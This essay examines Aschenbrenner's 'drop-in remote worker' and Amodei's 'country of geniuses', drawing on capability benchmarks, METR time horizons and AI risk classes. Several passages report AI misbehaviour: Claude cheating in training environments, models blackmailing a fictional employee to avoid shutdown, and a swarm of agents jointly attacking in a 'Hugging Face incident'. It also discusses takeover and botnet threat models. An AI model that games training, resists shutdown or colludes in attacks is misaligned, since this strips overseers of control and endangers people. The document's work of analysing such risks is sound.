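The argument assumes that companies are slow to adopt AI mainly because it is hard to fit into their work. Some of the delay has other causes, such as liability, professional licensing and managers who don't trust the results. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choice could slow the spread of AI in medicine and law. Even an ideal worker needs someone to decide what it should do, and a company that hired 10,000 people in one morning would struggle to give them all useful work.

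If he is right, there would be little warning in economic statistics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI researchers Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. One would expect this before a sonic boom, but also if the models were simply worse at jobs than at benchmarks. The researchers favor explanations of the second kind: benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

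### The job that matters most

Replacing office staff could cause great hardship, but it isn't the danger that Aschenbrenner has in mind. His argument depends on a single remote job, that of AI researcher, and goes roughly like this:

1. AI research happens mostly on computers, so an AI that can do remote jobs can do this one.
2. A company with one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, which Aschenbrenner thinks would mean millions.
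3. Those millions could make a decade's worth of progress in algorithms in a year or less.
4. They would also solve whatever still stood in the way of automating everything else, such as robotics.
5. Superintelligence would follow soon afterward.

Later essays in the series explain why he finds this frightening. Nobody has a reliable way to control systems much smarter than people, and a hostile government might steal the systems.

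Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms had been making AI training about three times as efficient every year, or about 100,000 times over a decade. His third step is more cautious than it looks. If the leading companies had a few thousand researchers between them, a few million would be about 1,000 times as many, but he expects them to make progress only ten times as fast. This allows for a lot of duplicated effort and waiting for chips, and corresponds to a λ of about one third in the growth equation for PASTA.

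The count is less certain, because it depends on how much computation replaces one person. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a week of a researcher's thinking is 240,000 tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At that price, the week would cost $9.60, or a little under $2 per working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. At $2 a day each, that should pay for more than 1,000 extra researchers.

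When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. By that answer, six people with agents are worth about ten without, so each person's agents are worth about two thirds of a colleague. Survey answers like this are rough, and much of the bill is probably for text that the agents read rather than write. But the gap between 1,000 and two thirds is so large that the conversion must be badly wrong as a guide to useful research, at least for now. A company with enough chips for a million researchers by this conversion may have far fewer in practice.

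The argument also requires much less than a drop-in remote worker. Aschenbrenner says that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". A company could therefore start an intelligence explosion before any drop-in remote worker existed, using automated researchers that would be very bad at working as travel agents or bookkeepers.

### The human yardstick returns

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and his standard for AI is a human employee. This looks like the kind of comparison with people that Karnofsky and Carlsmith had tried to replace with their newer terms.

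The comparison to a remote worker makes sense as a guide to economic effects. Offices run on software, habits and contracts designed for people, so an AI that resembles an employee should spread through them faster than one that doesn't. For this purpose, the AI only needs to fit into a workplace as an employee would, whether or not it thinks or feels like a person.

The drop-in remote worker is a worse guide to danger, because anyone waiting for a convincing employee would miss a system that did brilliant research in some unfamiliar way but failed at ordinary tasks such as writing a polite email. An AI company would willingly spend a year rearranging its work around such a system.

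Access is the part of the comparison that bears directly on risk. A new employee gets passwords, a company email address and permission to read internal files. In OpenAI's replayed coding requests, GPT-6 Astra had to take a credential to read Slack messages. A drop-in worker would have that sort of access from its first day, because it would need it to do the job.

The image of an artificial employee might also encourage companies to build systems that are more independent than they need. A firm could automate its bookkeeping with one program that reads invoices and another that flags odd payments, much as Drexler proposed, and neither would need to work on the company's accounts unsupervised for a week. Some of the integration work that Aschenbrenner regards as a nuisance consists of deciding where a person should check the results. If the selling point of a drop-in worker is that a company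 doesn't have to reorganize anything, the company may never build in those checks.

Companies would want independent agents whatever anyone called them, because supervision is expensive. Aschenbrenner was predicting a product, and his phrase "drop-in remote worker" probably did little to create demand for it. That is a fair defense of him, but it doesn't justify giving every automated task to an agent with an employee's freedom.

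### Uneven ability

AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder to people. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tried Anthropic's newest public model before its launch, calls this "jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. From one prompt, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard, which as far as Mollick can tell has no public instructions for this, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick still found important areas where it was much worse than people. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

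This is a serious problem for the idea of a worker that can do *any* remote job. A job consists of many tasks, and an employee who is superb at nine of them but very bad at the tenth still needs a colleague to do that one. If the tenth task is judging whether the other nine are worth doing, the colleague has to be fairly senior.

Even if Aschenbrenner's argument needs only one job, that of the AI researcher, that job is also a bundle of tasks. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% of the time when launching them, and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's staff remain central to building AI.

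### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that AI companies pay for elaborate training environments to teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn it on the job. Patel argues that if models were about to learn the same way, this preparation would be a waste of money, so the companies' spending suggests that they don't expect it soon.

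Patel also applies the point to automated researchers, which some people expect to discover how to make AI learn from experience. He finds it "super implausible" that AIs lacking a learning ability that children have would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

The argument about spending is the weaker of the two. As Patel acknowledges, it can be cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it than to have every copy learn it separately, and a company would do that even if its models learned very well. His point about researchers is harder to answer, although a system doesn't always need an ability to discover how it works. Since he wrote, an Anthropic researcher working with Claude models has produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for even longer, and nobody has reported that those models learn on the job as people do.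 However, "learn from experience" lacks the precise statement that a mathematical problem has.

Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this difficulty in a footnote. He notes that a person who studies a textbook turns what they read into lasting skill through practice, while a model that reads one during a task has no equivalent way to store what it learned. Giving the model the company's documents every morning partly makes up for this, but much of what an experienced employee knows isn't written down, such as which client always changes their mind in the final week of a project.

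### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the second ingredient, long independent work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% chance of success, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

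The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

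The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By 2026 the test was becoming too easy for the best models. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but the newest models still failed few of them. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

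*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, covers longer and harder tasks. It reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, 27 hours is about 160,000 tokens of thinking, which falls in his "workweek" row. At the same rate of doubling, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, around September 2027. That would fit his description of a worker who can go away for weeks.

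It is less clear whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive than it looked, but not the recent part, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

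A more basic doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself had described: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A model that can do a software task that takes a professional three days has an ability that some employer would pay for. But he is right that an employee also has to do the parts of a job that METR's original tasks left out.

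METR likens its task times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because the professionals it times know nothing about a project before they begin. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. In Aschenbrenner's terms, the time horizon tests independent work but not onboarding.

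The November update added some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the failure to design a useful test counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's timetable, because designing tests is part of an AI researcher's job.

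### Inside the AI companies

Data from real research suggest much shorter horizons. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

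Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, a more sensible standard for anyone who has to rely on the work. That length was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter raised by Naam to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's chart showed four hours at the same success rate for Claude Mythos Preview early in the year. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

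Naam's comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an OpenAI researcher can do more in an hour than a newcomer can. He mentions an estimate that the expert might be up to ten times faster, but that would not fully explain the gaps he calculates, which are more than 30-fold. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, an employee who can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work at a time needs a lot of supervision.

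### Tests on paid work

The most direct test of a remote worker is to give it work that somebody has paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this in the Remote Labor Index, first published in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed attempts had corrupt files, were unfinished or were amateurish.

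Those agents are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% result doesn't show what their successors can do. The design is still valuable because it includes work that software can't grade. For example, an architect's client wants drawings that agree with one another and look professional, and will quickly notice if they don't.

Epoch AI has more recently tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job and found that AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and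 GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its scoring guide.

A score of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the jobs. A research article that meets two thirds of an editor's requirements isn't ready to publish, and finding and fixing the rest can take much of the time needed to write the article from scratch. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the two newest models at the top of its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard.

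Epoch is one small organization, and 11 tasks can't represent remote work in general. But results on other tests are similar. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times. On a test of finding and using the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI results reported by IBTimes UK. Getting a question right five times out of five is a demanding standard, but a finance department might reasonably require that consistency.

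### The forecast for 2027

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He reached that date by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2027, he expected two or three from more computing power and about two from better algorithms. His best guess for the total was five, or 100,000-fold, with a range from three to six. That roughly matched the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected a similar leap in ability, plus further gains from unhobbling.

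The calculation estimates how much more effective computation a model might get, but not what jobs the model could then do. Aschenbrenner inferred that largely by analogy, arguing that if the last leap went from preschooler to high-schooler, the next should go from high-schooler to expert. Nothing guarantees that the next leap would also bring good judgment about which experiment is worth running. He admitted that the error bars were large and named a shortage of training data as one thing that could stall progress. He also thought that spending on computers could not keep growing so quickly after the early 2030s, so if AGI had not arrived by then, it might be a long way off.

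With a year to go, much of what he predicted has happened. Models solve science problems that would take people with doctorates days, and they use computers quite well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with a login screen, an installer and permanent file storage. Anthropic chose the example, and a prototype operating system is a familiar kind of project with many parts that software can test, but in 2024 no model could work on anything for eight days.

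AI models are well behind on onboarding and judgment. The best models do not yet meet the standard of one small research organization, and METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. A drop-in remote worker by 2027 is still possible, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. OpenAI's own goal is slightly later. It says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

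## The country of geniuses in a datacenter

Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker only has to match a human employee, but Amodei imagined an AI that outdoes every human employee and whose owner could run millions of copies of it. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in a 2024 essay about AI's potential benefits, and returned to the phrase in January 2026 to ask how much harm such a country could do.

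### The six properties

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), wrote that he disliked the term AGI, and used "powerful AI" instead. He expected it to be similar to today's language models, though it might combine several of them, and gave it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
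- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all of this better than the most capable humans in the world.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
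- It has no body, but it can control robots, laboratory equipment and other tools through a computer. In theory it could design robots for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or slow software, may hold the copies back.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained to specialize.

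Amodei repeated this list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks. The list does not specify the AI's goals, so the geniuses could be completely obedient or have motives that no human would recognize.

AI systems of late 2026 already do some of what the list describes. They have proved famous open theorems and written an operating system from scratch. The second property is much further off, because it requires AI to beat the best humans at everything a person can do remotely. In November, Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, and none met the standard it sets for ordinary employees. Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In June 2026 he thought it likely if existing trends continued for another year or two.

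An AI without a body could still get physical work done by directing people. Amodei pictures an AI biologist telling people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. In the January essay, he adds that AI could pay people to do things for it, and that people already do a great deal of work for employers they have never met. This is his answer to the problem of laboratories and factories, which stands between current AI and PASTA, though the people AI hires would still work at human speed.

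### How many people the copies are worth

The fifth property depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. The chips used for training can therefore run a great many copies afterward.

Karnofsky had already based an argument on the number of copies that could be run, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He considered an AI that could do anything a person working remotely could do but was no smarter than a person. Using estimates from a report on the cost of training, he calculated that whoever built the first such system could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google.

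Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 317 million years, or about 317 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky concluded that humanity would have a "civilization-level problem" if AIs with human-like skills were about as numerous as people and aimed to disempower them. The AIs would not need to be superintelligent, or even especially clever. Several hundred million AIs would be less than a tenth of the human population, so they would have to grow in number, or work faster than people, for their numbers alone to be as alarming.

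Amodei's country has fewer copies, but each is faster and much more capable. Five million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. At 100 times human speed, they would do as much as 500 million.

The January essay also uses the figure of 50 million, but reaches it differently. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to suppose that they also take ten actions for every one that anybody else takes. This country would do as much thinking as 500 million people at normal speed, even before accounting for its greater intelligence. By June he had raised the population to 100 million, but he gave no calculation for the increase.

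Speed and numbers help in different ways. If a project has ten steps that each take a person a year, and each step depends on the one before, 50 million people would need ten years to finish it. Copies that work ten times as fast could finish in one year if nothing outside the project delayed them. A country working at that speed would also have an advantage in a crisis, because it could do ten days' worth of preparation for each day its opponents had.

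This arithmetic doesn't measure how much useful work the copies would do. Aschenbrenner's similar method of converting computation into people would greatly overestimate how much help OpenAI's researchers get from AI. Amodei avoids part of this problem by assuming that each copy is a genius.

### What would worry a national security adviser

In the January essay, Amodei asks what would happen if the country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He casts the reader as a national security adviser to a major state who has to assess the danger. He thinks the adviser should worry about five things.

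| Class of risk | What could happen | Does the AI have to disobey? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The country turns out to be hostile and uses weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing to dominate the world. | Yes |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists use some of the geniuses to do far more damage than they could alone. | No |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else. | No |
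| Economic disruption | The country trades peacefully but puts masses of people out of work or concentrates wealth in a few hands. | No |
| Indirect effects | New technology changes the world so fast that some of the changes are destabilizing. | Not necessarily |

Carlsmith's argument about APS systems concerns only the first row. Even if an AI company solved that problem, so that its models always did what their users wanted, the next three would remain.

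Misuse for destruction is the clearest example. Amodei argues that few people are both able and willing to kill on a huge scale. Someone with the training to make a biological weapon usually has a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. An obedient genius could guide the disturbed person through the work, as technical support guides a customer through a computer problem. Amodei calls this version of the country "a country of mercenaries".

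Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If one attempt in 1,000 would have succeeded without AI, tripling the likelihood would still leave 997 failures. The danger would grow much more if AI also led many more people to think an attempt was worth making. He admits that most violent people may not have the patience for a project that takes months, and he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he doesn't want to rely on this, because a single successful attack could kill millions.

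He worries more about large organizations seizing power than small groups. A small group can cause destruction if attacking is much easier than defending, but a group that wants to rule has to overcome everyone else. He lists four things a country of geniuses could offer such a group: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of all communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and brilliant strategic advice. The Chinese Communist Party comes first on his list of actors to worry about, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He says that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

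Obedient AI makes this danger worse. Dictators need soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. Drones that always obey would remove that obstacle. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) therefore proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. This is sensible, but an AI that can refuse its commander for good reasons might also refuse for bad ones, so a measure against tyranny could make an autonomous takeover by AI slightly easier.

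The economic danger does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Amodei predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also estimates that a company behind a country of geniuses might take in $3 trillion a year. Labor across the economy is worth about $60 trillion a year, and the company would supply a quarter of it at a fifth of what people cost (60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3). He fears that replacing so much human labor would weaken democracy even if governments kept everyone fed, since ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy needs their work.

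Amodei calls indirect effects a catchall, and the category is hard to judge because it holds whatever the other four leave out. It includes medical advances that let people alter human intelligence, new religions invented by AI, and people who let an AI tell them what to say and do all day. An obedient AI could bring about most of these, and many of the effects in the category would be bad but not catastrophic. Economic disruption would also not be a catastrophe, in the sense used for AI risk, unless it broke down the social or political order.

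### Autonomy without a single story

Amodei doesn't think the usefulness of power makes a takeover inevitable, or even probable. His own account of how the geniuses might turn on people starts from the observation that AI models pick up strange behavior for many reasons. He expects some of that behavior to be coherent and persistent, especially as models get better at long tasks, and some of the persistent behavior to be destructive. For Amodei, the danger comes from the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability. He thinks it is enough to show that this combination is plausible, without predicting which behavior will cause the disaster.

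Several of his examples have little to do with wanting power. A model trained on many stories about AI rebelling might expect that it should rebel too. Another might reason that people deserve to die because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all other players. An AI might also want power simply because it has a power-hungry personality, as some people do.

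One of Anthropic's experiments shows how odd these failures can be. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat during training, but put it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand the environments. Cheating then no longer implied that Claude was bad. Few people would have predicted the problem or the solution from a theory about rational agents.

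In another experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was about to shut it down, and models from other companies often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial because they seem to push the model toward bad behavior. Amodei replies that training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. This is a good reply for the cheating experiment, which used real training environments, but it is less convincing for the blackmail experiment. There the question is whether a finished model would do this in a real office, and how well the test predicts that depends on how realistic it was.

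Amodei's account is harder to refute than Carlsmith's because it doesn't depend on any particular motive, but for the same reason it gives little idea of how likely a disaster is. Suppose one strange behavior in 100 is persistent, and one persistent behavior in 100 is seriously destructive. Then one strange behavior in 10,000 would be dangerous. If training produced a few dozen strange behaviors, probably none would be dangerous, but if it produced 100,000, about ten would be. Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of traps, but nobody has counted them.

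### Citizens and copies

The comparison with a country gives people a useful sense of scale. Governments are used to worrying about large, capable and possibly hostile populations. But the members of a human population differ from one another, which normally protects everyone else.

Suppose each of 50 million citizens has an independent 1% chance of being willing to join a coup. About 500,000 would join, leaving 49.5 million to stop them. Now suppose the citizens are copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training made every copy willing. The expected number of rebels is still 500,000, but there is a 99% chance that no copies would join and a 1% chance that all 50 million would.

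Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they receive different instructions and see different things. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact during the Hugging Face incident took part in the attack. They were far from unanimous, but it would be extraordinary for more than half of a human workforce to join a break-in.

Amodei uses the same point to answer people who hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check. AI companies train their models in similar ways, so models from different companies may fail together. The systems may even be built on a very small number of underlying models. He adds that a few bad AIs could do great harm with a weapon that is hard to defend against, however many good ones there were.

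In other respects, the comparison makes the AI look more secure than it would be. Real countries have territory, food and armies. A country of geniuses would start out in somebody else's buildings, running on somebody else's electricity, and its owner could switch it off. Being able to switch it off gives people a great advantage for as long as the owner wants to use it and the AI stays in the datacenter. On the other hand, other states can usually bargain with a real country because its people want to stay alive and prosper, and nobody knows whether the geniuses would want the same.

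In the thought experiment, the country also simply appears, so the adviser can only react to it. In reality, a company would build it over several years and make many choices about its character. Amodei's later writing emphasizes those choices much more.

### What the geniuses could not hurry

In 2024 Amodei took some trouble to say what intelligence can't do. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thought that a very intelligent AI would often be in the position of those pilots. Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

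- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Sometimes the data doesn't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a superb intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many things, such as faster clinical trials.
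- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Even so, he expected a country of geniuses to greatly speed up biology. He thought that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in the immune systems of bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, although no law of nature prevented them from realizing it sooner.

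A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought that Amodei still underestimated what smarter AI could do. The commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks were unavoidable, when AI would be putting far more thought into them than civilization has ever put into anything. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, quotes an opposing conjecture that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement makes little difference.

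Amodei's emphasis changed when he turned to risk. In 2024 he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". In January 2026 he compared a conflict between a military with a country of geniuses and one without to "a war between humans and mice". That comparison seems exaggerated for the first year or two, because the stronger military would still have to build its drones in factories and get its new weapons to work outside a simulation.

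But limits on intelligence matter less in a conflict than in medicine. A cure has to overcome the disease, however complicated it is, while an attacker only has to outdo a defender who faces the same laws of physics and the same slow factories. Even if intelligence is close to its limit, a slightly more intelligent attacker may still win every time. The limits would help most where a defender can rely on something that intelligence doesn't easily get around, such as a system with no internet connection.

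### Whether geniuses have to ask new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that the models in such a datacenter would not be geniuses. He said that AI training resembles school, because it rewards a model for giving answers that people already know. Scientists such as Copernicus and Einstein made their greatest contributions by questioning what others took for granted. On this view, the models would be like excellent students and would never start a scientific revolution.

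The results of 2026 count against part of Wolf's argument. There was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for an excellent student to look up or for anyone to train a model on. The attack on HAWK also depended on a symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. Wolf underestimated, or at least did not emphasize, how much a system could discover by answering questions that nobody else could.

His point about asking questions has held up better. People posed the famous problems that AI solved this year, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. Models also failed to design useful new tests of AI for METR, which required deciding what was worth finding out. Models may learn to choose good questions next, but solving open problems is not strong evidence that they will.

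If Wolf is right, the country would bring fewer benefits than Amodei hopes, and progress in AI research might still depend on people to choose its direction. But the national security adviser would still have reason to worry about misuse. Terrorists and generals already know what they want to ask, so a country of excellent students who can solve almost any problem would be dangerous enough in their hands.

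### A country that somebody owns

In January, Amodei wrote that the country of geniuses could be a hostile power, a supply of mercenaries or a dictator's possession. In his June essay, he wrote about it mainly as something for a nation to own. He imagines 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, making drones, developing weapons, analyzing intelligence and advancing science. He thinks a nation with powerful AI could have the same advantage over one three years behind as an army of Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to its adversaries.

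This use of the image can be criticized for encouraging rivalry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about restricting chip exports but did not think an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. The word "country" does seem to encourage that framing. People expect countries to have enemies and allies, and an adviser whose job is to protect one state will naturally ask how that state can get the geniuses first. An adviser who worked for humanity as a whole would take a different view of a problem that threatened everybody, such as a flaw shared by all the models.

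The Chinese reaction to Amodei's later call for a slowdown suggests that suspicion was already high. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei heads an American company and had spent years arguing for keeping advanced chips out of China, so a friendlier metaphor would probably not have changed their minds.

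Amodei also has a serious reason to think about states, because if AI can make a dictatorship permanent, it matters a great deal who has the most powerful AI. His argument is weakest where it treats a lead as protection against all five classes of risk. A lead over China helps a democracy resist conquest and may give it time to be careful, but it doesn't make the democracy's own AI systems obedient or help the people those systems put out of work.

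### Whether danger begins at the size of a country

Fifty million geniuses is an odd threshold for danger, since a thousand might already be a threat, and if AI keeps improving, there could one day be trillions, far more than a national security adviser could deal with. The number comes mainly from a prediction about hardware. In 2024 Amodei thought that the clusters of chips planned for about 2027 could run millions of copies of a model, so a "country" is an easily pictured description of roughly the scale he expected companies to reach next.

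The number of AI copies matters more for some of the five classes of danger than for others. Replacing half of all office staff or following every citizen with a drone takes a large population of AIs, but a terrorist who wants a new pathogen might need only one genius. For this danger, Amodei's condition that the AI can run in millions of copies matters only because it makes geniuses cheap to rent.

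By September, Amodei was concerned about AI that fell well short of a country of geniuses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face incident had shown him that a swarm of agents could act like a "fanatically devoted collective", with members that sacrificed themselves for the group.

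Little damage resulted, but he thought a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The 1,200 agents in the July incident would make up about one forty-thousandth of the country he had imagined in January. They were good at hacking, could communicate, and had a goal that led them to break the rules, but they were not geniuses at everything. Hundreds of billions of dollars is below the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and a botnet would not by itself disempower humanity. But a persistent botnet would get around the most reassuring difference between the copies and a real country, which is that someone can shut down the datacenter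 where the copies run.

Amodei's forecast is hard to check, since nobody can safely test whether a swarm could take over the internet. It is also a worry about what could happen, with no probability given. Still, it is more useful to a government than the warning about 50 million geniuses, because it specifies an ability and a date and suggests what to defend.

### From preparing for the country to slowing its arrival

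The nearer dangers changed what Amodei recommended. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies held back. He favored restricting China's access to chips and using some of the time gained to build AI more carefully. Domestically, he wanted to begin with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and to add stricter rules as evidence of danger accumulated.

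In June, Amodei decided that enough evidence had arrived. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer systems had proved that AI was now a tool of "global and national strategic consequence." He expected biological dangers to follow soon, and serious autonomy risks perhaps shortly after. He compared advanced AI to airplanes, which can kill many people if their makers are careless, and wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models. He thought stricter measures might be necessary if AI later became more like the material for nuclear weapons.

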